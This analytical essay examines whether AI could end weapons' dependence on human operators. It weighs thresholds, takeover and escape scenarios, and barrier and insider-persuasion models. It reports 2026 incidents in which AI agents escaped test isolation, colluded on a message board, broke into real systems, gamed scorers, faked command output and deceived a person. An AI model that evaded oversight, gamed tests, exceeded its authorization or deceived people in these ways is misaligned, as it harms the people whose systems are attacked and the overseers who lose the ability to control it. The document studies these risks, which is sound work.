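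Some of the remaining workers are better able to act as a check than others. Someone who refills a machine for a remote customer may not know what the experiment is for. An experienced operator who has to work out why an experiment failed is more likely to notice that something is wrong. If AI takes over the troubleshooting first and leaves the restocking to people, a laboratory could lose most of the restraint its workers provide even if it keeps most of them.

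### Hired or deceived helpers

In its study of extinction, RAND took pathogens more seriously than nuclear weapons. Vermeer, the study's lead researcher, wrote in Scientific American that pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, though even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, concluded that RAND could not tell whether its scenario was a likely route to extinction but could not rule it out.

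The RAND team's scenario still relied on humans to oversee and carry out the attack. To act in the physical world, an AI system would need either human help or "generally capable robotics". To kill everyone, it would also have to keep itself running as the people who maintain power stations and data centres died. An AI system, or a person using one, could cause a terrible epidemic without solving that last problem.

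A common reply is that the helpers need not know what they are helping with. Sotos recounts a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligence designs a microbe, then recruits or tricks people into obtaining supplies and making it. The discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* includes a similar suggestion that an AI system could have a few people make weapons "for a bogus reason", although in that scenario the system already controls the population.

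A project could depend completely on deceived helpers without facing resistance from them, as Ukraine reportedly did with the lorry drivers who carried its hidden drones. But someone can drive a lorry well without knowing what is inside. Developing a biological weapon involves repeated failure, and people who understand only a fragment of the work are badly placed to find out what went wrong. Past secret programmes had this problem. AI might reduce it by keeping track of the whole project while each person saw one part, but it would still depend on what those people noticed and reported. Hong and colleagues' novices often didn't show their AI advisers what was in front of them, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to do. More skilled helpers would give more useful reports, but they would also be more likely to ask awkward questions.

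The reply therefore shows that needing human workers does not guarantee safety, though it does not establish that today's AI could manage such a project. Laboratories and suppliers can also make deception harder by checking who their customers are and what they intend to do, which gives workers back some of the knowledge they need to refuse.

An AI with capable robots would not need to deceive people. In a separate paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND recommends building robots for specialised jobs, setting minimum security levels and banning especially risky combinations of abilities. It concedes that most, if not all, such restrictions would have an economic cost.

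### Who could stop it, and when

No government has announced that it is using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and treaties forbid almost every country from making them. A state that broke those treaties would have a motive to delegate the work to AI, since a smaller staff is easier to hide. An AI system trying to obtain such weapons without authorization would need access to a suitable laboratory. Companies already sell remote access to automated laboratories, so it might get in as an ordinary customer, without having to breach security like that around a missile.

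People can stop work inside a laboratory by cutting the power, withholding supplies or fitting safety locks that no software can override, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends. After a chemical attack, rescuers can move people away and treat them while the substance disperses. Once a contagious pathogen is released, nobody can recall it, and governments can only try to detect it, slow its spread and develop treatments.

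A release could also be accidental. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior American officials, responded to an imaginary pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises explored how a government might cope and did not estimate how likely such a virus is. An accidental release involves no order that someone could refuse, so the people who could prevent it are those who decide whether to make the organism.

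## Checking whether AI could take weapons it was not given

Seizure probably requires more capable AI than delegation or concentration, because the AI has to get past a weapon's defenders without a body, money or an official identity. The claim that AI would end human dependence therefore relies on superintelligence most heavily here.

### The argument from checkpoints

Many sceptics think people would have plenty of chances to stop such a system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this view from popular writing and reconstructs them as a formal argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid the threat of an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer by not building one. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity,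 chips and data centres, and so would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine wiping them out and turn it off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

In the formal version of the argument, people can prevent the disaster because they can intervene at five checkpoints. They choose whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. They can also shut it down. Much of the argument's appeal is that people need to succeed at only one checkpoint.

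Swoboda and colleagues think only the first checkpoint offers much hope. They point out that a superintelligence would by definition far exceed people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and exploit unknown flaws in military networks, so it would not need anyone to give it access to weapons. It would also foresee attempts to shut it down, and could copy itself to many places or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

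They also doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, or agree not to build it. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. That evidence is now weaker, since OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after an accident of its own. But a temporary pause by one company is far less than an agreement among rivals.

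### From intelligence to access

The reply has to show that a superintelligence could reach a guarded weapon, but it relies mainly on the definition of superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence would be at least as good as people at planning, persuading and finding software flaws, so a sceptic who accepts that one exists can't deny it those skills. But the skills might not be enough. The best chess program will lose to a competent amateur if it starts with a king and one pawn against a full set of pieces. Similarly, a system could be better than any human hacker and still find no route to a weapon whose controls are not connected to anything it can reach.

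Swoboda and colleagues mostly list things that a superintelligence *could* do. Their list refutes the claim that checkpoints guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that every checkpoint would fail. Where weapons are concerned, they assume in their reply much of the power that they need to prove a superintelligence would have.

The sceptics' argument also has a weak step, which is the assumption that people will intervene if they have the opportunity. People would first have to notice the danger, agree on what it meant and act in time.

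Suppose a weapon sits behind five barriers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, and they fail independently. A single attempt then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through all five, but an AI system that could make 100,000 attempts without anyone noticing would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one administrator's account opened four of the barriers, and the system had a one-in-ten chance of stealing that account, each attempt would have a 1 in 100 chance, because only the fifth barrier would remain. Several barriers therefore protect a weapon well only if they don't share a weakness and if failed attempts raise an alarm. Repeated attempts are easier to hide on a computer network, where software can make thousands in an afternoon, than at a guarded gate, where thousands of people could not try to enter unnoticed.

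### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken unauthorised actions against real computer systems. These incidents are evidence of how agents behave around barriers. All of them happened during tests of hacking ability, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest such incident. OpenAI meant its agents to work on hacking puzzles in isolation, without internet access. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own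 research clusters. Most of this was done by an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and OpenAI found that their extra effort did not improve their scores. The agents faked the output of commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, but these seem to have been trials that were easy to notice, and the agents only rarely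 appeared to be trying to deceive humans. The investigators relied almost entirely on one week of data supplied by OpenAI and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene but did not recognise it. In late May, a team there noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents were doing, so they had the affected system rebuilt and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents therefore did not need superhuman planning to get past the staff. Shutdown did work once OpenAI attempted it. After an alert on 19 July, the company began stopping the tests, and it later quarantined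 the model.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it had live access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

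The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued and got into a database containing several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Only six of 141,006 runs were involved, about one in 23,500, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

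The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 accounting for 17 of the actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, so they had not escaped from anything. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and states that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

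These incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes exceed what people authorised and attack real civilian systems without a human directing them. None of the incidents involved a weapon or any physical action. They are weak evidence that agents want power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. OpenAI found that some agents had dropped their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group, which resembles gathering power, though the group's aim was still to pass a test. An agent that broke into a launcher's controls to improve its score could still do as much damage as one that wanted to rule. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

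### Attacks on simulated networks

It is easier to measure how well AI can break into a network than what it will try to do. AISI builds imitation networks and tells models to attack them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

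By May the results had improved, with Mythos Preview completing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had completed before. The second result matters more for weapons because industrial control systems run physical machinery.

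In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend, although AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new trend. OpenAI has since rated a later model, Astra, at its Critical level for cyber capability.

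AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Weapons have not always been well defended against hacking. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. Two testers gained access to one system in an hour and full control of it in a day. The Pentagon has had years to fix those flaws, and some officials thought the tests were unrealistic. Still, if two people could take control of a system in a day, an AI would not need to be superintelligent to take over a poorly protected one.

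### Sceptics who think the danger lies elsewhere

Sotos, whose calculation about biologists suggested that one superintelligence would add little to the danger, bases that conclusion on a distinction between "central" and "peripheral" systems. A central system does the thinking, and it affects the world only through peripheral systems such as weapons, laboratories and words. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world would therefore be harmless. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it killed a million people in two years because it was connected to the Soviet security services, and it could not have done so in Switzerland.

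The most dangerous peripheral systems already exist, and people control them, which is why Sotos expects the danger from people to come first. In his model, *N* people can each end civilisation with a yearly probability *P*, and civilisation has an even chance of lasting

ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) years.

Adding one more entity with the same *P* shortens this by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square of *N*. With 30,000 biologists at one in a million each, the reduction is less than seven hours. Even a murderous superintelligence can add little to the total risk if the danger from people is already high. If people have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can raise that chance by at most one percentage point.

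This cap on the added risk disappears if people deal with the human danger first, as Sotos wants. The more they reduce it, the more difference superintelligence would make. If governments cut the number of dangerous biologists from 3,000 to 30, his formula would give civilisation an even chance of lasting about 23,000 years. Adding the superintelligence he considers, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, would reduce that figure to less than 14 years.

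His practical advice is sounder than his title, because a well-guarded weapon is harder for a human or an AI to steal. He also rejects the idea that defence against a superintelligence is hopeless. Its plan might need physical things that don't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. Building them would take time however clever the plan was, and people could interfere during that time. They would not have that time if a weapon were already loaded and connected to a network.

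Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system's capability is different from its power to change its surroundings, and that people decide how much power to give it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. In their account, people give AI power slowly in risky settings. A system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and one that stole things to save time would fail early. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, with risks arising when people deploy AI.

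For weapons this is a strong argument, since an army can simply keep a capable system away from them. But OpenAI's research model gained power that people had meant to withhold. It had not been released when it attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had chosen to give it internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the remedy was ordinary engineering. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. So the precautions existed or soon would, but OpenAI had not applied them to the tests that needed them, and an army in a hurry could make the same mistake.

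Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said in a September 2026 story carried by the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments about AI "just don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. The arguments may help with recruitment, but that doesn't make them wrong.

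His criticism is stronger on substance, and some people who take the risk seriously have conceded part of it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, admitted that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically do not spell out the physical steps and instead present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence.

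Defenders often answer that you can know a much stronger chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will play. That confidence rests on a huge record of games between strong and weak players. No such record exists for superintelligence and guarded weapons, so sceptics can reasonably ask how an AI would take them. However, Guerrero-Saade was dismissing scenarios of human extinction, and seizing a weapon would be much easier. A few hundred stolen drones could kill a great many people without threatening the species.

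### The barriers around a weapon

A weapon would be harder to seize if more of its control were physical. Cyber weapons have less protection than other weapons and hardly any physical barrier, because an agent that can break into a power company's network does not need to obtain a separate weapon.

*Isolated networks.* Armies keep the controls of many important weapons off the internet, so hostile software has to arrive on a disk, in a spare part or through an update. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, still reached the isolated Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz and reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges, as Chin recounts. Journalists later reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get it inside. But Stuxnet only broke machines, which is easier than putting them to use. In 2011 the American air force found malicious software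 on portable drives and ground computers that supported its Predator and Reaper drones, but said it had not reached the separate system that pilots use to fly them.

If the code that arms a weapon is kept only on paper or in someone's memory, an intruder with complete control of the computers still can't find it on them. This protection disappears if officials copy the code onto a network for convenience.

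*Guards.* An AI system without robots can't walk through a gate, and a guard may notice an unexpected visitor whom software wouldn't flag. But guards also fail. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and painted slogans on the building that stores its enriched uranium before they were stopped.

*Maintenance.* A small attack drone may fly for half an hour or less and carries one explosive charge. An AI that seized a thousand of them could use them once, and would then need people or capable robots to build, arm and charge the next thousand. It is therefore most plausible that an AI would seize weapons somebody else had already prepared and use them in a single attack. Holding an arsenal for months would be much harder, because mechanics could stop work once they learned that an AI was giving the orders.

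Delegation weakens most of these barriers. Sending a drone fleet its orders and updates over a network is convenient but makes the fleet somewhat less isolated, and automating a depot leaves fewer mechanics who could walk out.

### Persuading and deceiving insiders

Each of these barriers has people who can open it, and an AI system might get them to do so by bribing them, threatening to reveal a secret, posing as a commander or inventing an emergency. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would use such methods to get past human checkpoints.

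In one of AISI's runs in July 2026, Mythos 5 kept up a series of potentially deceptive actions, in the institute's view, towards a real person. Scientific American reports that AISI called it the clearest case it had seen of an agent doing this without specific instructions. Agents in the same tests also contacted real people with malicious files. These cases show that a current model may try to deceive people without being told to, but the attempts failed, and nobody involved was guarding a weapon.

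The evidence from OpenAI's agents is mixed. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it flagged the idea as possible manipulation and invited objections, and another agent told it not to send the email. Some agents refused to join the attack at all. But one that had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although the sender had no authority to give it. If an army replaced its guards with AI, the AI guards might therefore be easier to persuade than human ones.

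Controlled experiments on humans have mostly tested much less demanding requests. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 people emails designed to make them click a link. Messages written automatically by AI fooled 54 per cent of recipients, the same share as messages written by human experts. Generic junk mail fooled 12 per cent. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which conversations with AI shifted political opinions by several percentage points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. All those models are now old, and later ones are probably better at fooling and persuading people.

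However, clicking a link or changing an opinion carries almost no risk. An officer who helps a stranger take a weapon knowingly risks prison, and has instructions to report anyone who asks. Some insiders do betray their countries. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold secret code material to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years. But Walker approached the Soviet embassy himself. A stranger looking for someone like him must risk approaching many loyal people who could report the request.

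Suppose each officer an AI system approaches has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping and a 1 in 5 chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. If the system keeps trying, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it. Now suppose it can identify officers who are in debt or resentful, so that both chances are 1 in 20. It then succeeds half the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that choosing whom to approach could matter more than eloquence. A system with access to personnel files and private messages would choose better, so armies have a reason to protect those records as carefully as the weapons.

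An officer who is deceived into believing that a fake order is real has no reason to report it. Requiring officers to confirm unusual orders through a second channel makes deception harder, unless the same intruder controls both channels. Face-to-face confirmation is slow, but an AI system without a convincing body can't fake it.

A weapon that an AI system can get only by persuading or deceiving an officer still depends on a human. An army can strengthen this check with better vetting, a second signature and time to ask questions. It loses the check if it replaces the officer with software that the AI system can access.

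## Choosing a threshold for when human operators are no longer needed

Proposals to slow or regulate AI usually need a threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when companies develop AI "above a specified capability level". For dangerous weapons, what matters is when a weapon stops needing particular people. A capability threshold can miss that point, because AI might cross it while weapons still need as many people as before, or armies might replace those people without any AI system crossing it.

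Writers have based their thresholds on general intelligence, particular dangerous abilities, whether AI could survive without people, the computing power used in training, and the jobs machines already do.

### General intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks." Applying this definition would require comparing a system with skilled people across most kinds of mental work, and no government or institute is responsible for announcing the result.

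A system that met this definition could very probably plan an attack or design a weapon with little help. But the definition covers only cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence confined to a data centre could not replace a missile mechanic. Militaries have also replaced people without superintelligence, as with Phalanx and Perimeter. The definition is most useful for judging seizure and weapons not yet invented, where the obstacle may be a lack of intelligence.

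Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer threshold. It usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. OpenAI said "Welcome to the AGI era" when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether or not that claim was justified, it did not change who was responsible for guarding and launching the world's missiles.

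In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Before its model passed a limit, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. At the first limit, it would mainly have to prove that people could still monitor the model.

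Perplexity is only distantly related to weapons, but monitoring is more relevant because an officer who can't follow a system's reasoning may have only nominal control over what it recommends. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a system that behaves as they intend, if its abilities far exceeded what they could understand.

### Dangerous abilities

AI companies publish thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves AI. A model at the High level makes an existing danger considerably worse, for instance by meaningfully helping people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no real precedent.

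The Critical levels come close to describing the end of human dependence, but a model can reach them in more than one way. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". A model can therefore be rated Critical whether or not the laboratory work still depends on an expert who could refuse to continue.

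In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems "given only a high level desired goal". A person still has to supply the goal, but such a model could let one person manage without the many specialists in a state's hacking unit, any of whom might object to a target.

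The Critical level for self-improvement means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research agent or, later, by faster progress, with a generational improvement in models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasting several months. This level concerns the people who build AI rather than those who operate weapons, although AI researchers can also refuse to help a would-be ruler.

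OpenAI sets no level for some of the abilities most relevant to seizure. It lists surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources only as a subject for research, and does the same for long attacks that no human directs and for nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

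The top tiers in that document largely repeat the Critical wording, but for biological and chemical weapons OpenAI adds the example of a model that "autonomously executes full design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline". This goes well beyond laboratory work, and is the closest OpenAI comes in either document to describing a weapon that can be made and used without people. But it is only an example, and a model could reach the tier without doing it.

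Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers stronger groups, such as teams with expert support, and new weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Both thresholds concern AI that helps people, and a project that used a CB-2 model might still need every member of its team. The thresholds are therefore a better guide to how many groups could build such a weapon than to whether a group could build one without its specialists.

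Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" for AI. One is reached when AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Another, which the company calls exploratory, is reached when AI is so stealthy and aware of its situation that the company cannot rule out the AI undermining human control. The automation level is a good model for a weapons threshold because it concerns replacing a whole team. No developer appears to have published an equivalent for the staff of a missile wing.

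The companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, managers accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The company may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't show that it hasn't. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

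OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and released the model on 3 September. It also promised, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. These reviews change what the company does about a dangerous ability, but they do not change the threshold at which it calls the ability Critical.

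In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and threaten humanity rather than just public safety. He thought this further stage might arrive relatively soon and might require much stricter rules, but he gave no test for when it would begin. For real nuclear materials, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

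In November, Amodei (2026) returned to regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles for new laws. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that one of them would stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards. Such a law would need a series of thresholds, and lawmakers would have to decide what each one measured.

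### Surviving without people

RAND's study of extinction listed four conditions an AI system would have to meet to kill everyone. It would need extinction as its objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

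That is a very high bar, because the list describes the end of humanity. A ruler who sent AI-controlled drones to massacre a city would supply the objective himself, and the drones would only have to work until the massacre was over. He would not have to deceive anyone if his few remaining staff were loyal.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a threshold that resembles the last item on RAND's list. AI would be *self-sufficient* if it could sustain itself and keep growing after every human had died. Machines would have to run the power stations, mine the raw materials, make the chips and repair one another.

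An AI system could keep running for a while without people and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a data centre has its own solar panels and batteries, and that a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. Half of the chips would still work after six and a half years, though a failed cooling pump might shut the data centre down much sooner. But even a system that could run for only a month without people, and so was far from self-sufficient, would have time to use a stolen weapon.

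Cotra's threshold is about whether AI depends on people in general, but a weapon depends on *particular* people. Miners and power workers could keep an army's computers running for years without having a chance to refuse a strike. A ruler could therefore stop needing his officers long before AI stopped needing miners. If AI became self-sufficient, that would be strong evidence that machines could do nearly every human job, including replacing the tritium in warheads. But by then, rulers might have gone many years without a human check on their use of drones.

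### Computing power used in training

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to state as numbers, and developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a model's training will take before they begin. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Amodei wants models above a computing threshold to undergo independent testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

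The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, chose much lower limits for a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs of more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the largest group exempt from registration would need almost five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

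None of these numbers measures whether a weapon needs human operators. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations to train, about a millionth of the treaty's ceiling. Software of roughly that size can help a drone follow a vehicle, while a model trained with a hundred million times as much computing power might only draft advertisements.

The better argument for these limits is that they give early warning. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, and Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one line that should trigger a response. In reply, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state that waited for this line to be crossed would be reacting about as late as anyone could. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a country could advance in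 small steps that never seem to justify an attack. General models also gain the ability to do AI research without anyone aiming for it, and foreign spies would struggle to judge how much of that ability a model had. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can see.

A rule that took effect only when AI could replace every human weapons operator would give governments little time to respond. A limit on computing power would give them more time, but it would also block a lot of AI that militaries would never use.

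### Jobs that machines already do

An auditor could examine the weapon instead of testing AI, using the earlier questions about which human roles machines now fill and who can still prevent its use. Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon is a narrow version of this approach because it covers only selecting and engaging targets.

A government could set a minimum number of people who must each be able to block a weapon's use. Suppose it wants an unlawful order to have at most a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and suppose people decide independently. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the government needs 45 people. If the chance is 20 per cent, 11 are enough, but if it is only 1 per cent, the government needs 230. These refusal rates are invented. Because the number needed depends on the actual rate, a count alone can't establish that a check is strong, though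 a fall from 45 people to three would weaken it at any of the rates above.

In June Amodei proposed a rule of this kind, based on how a system is used. He wanted fully autonomous weapons, and any systems that coordinate them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and oversight by senior humans. The rule would apply to a simple drone swarm as much as to one directed by a superintelligence.

An audit has serious drawbacks. Armies keep much of the necessary information secret, and a check that exists on paper may have little effect in practice. An audit would also show that weapons no longer depend on human operators only after the change has happened. It would give no warning of a seizure, because an AI system could break into a drone fleet in which it previously had no role.

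### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | What is observed | Who judges | Route it covers | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Performance against people on nearly all mental work | Nobody appointed | Seizure; concentration through new weapons | No agreement that it has been |
| First limit on superintelligence (OpenAI) | Perplexity, other tests and whether people can monitor the model | Not settled | Mainly seizure | Still a proposal |
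| Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Attacks on well-protected systems with little or no human help | OpenAI | Concentration, seizure | Yes, by GPT-6 Astra |
| Critical in biology (OpenAI) | Help for experts with new threats, or a full production cycle without people | OpenAI | Concentration, seizure | No announcement that it has been |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Help for capable groups with new weapons | Anthropic | Concentration | Not by Claude Mythos 5, as of June 2026 |
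| Fully automated AI research (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Whether AI can replace researchers | Each company | All three, indirectly | No announcement that it has been |
| Requirements for extinction (RAND) | Objective, physical control, deception and survival | Nobody appointed | Seizure | No |
| Self-sufficiency (Cotra) | Whether machines can maintain and reproduce everything they need | Nobody appointed | All three, but very late | No |
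| 10²⁴ training operations (MIRI's draft treaty) | Computing power | Inspectors under the treaty | None directly | Yes, by 2023 |
| Human roles handed over | Who can still prevent a weapon's use | Armies, legislators or auditors | Delegation, concentration | For some roles |

The CB-2 entry comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A model below a threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups.

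### Placing two current models

GPT-6 Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than the framework's wording about human intervention, because a person could still guide some of the steps. Astra also needs the right tools and access, which someone has to provide or leave unguarded.

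Astra is almost certainly far above MIRI's computing limit too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. But Astra is far from self-sufficient, because people make its chips and maintain its data centres. No public information suggests that it launches, guards or repairs any weapon.

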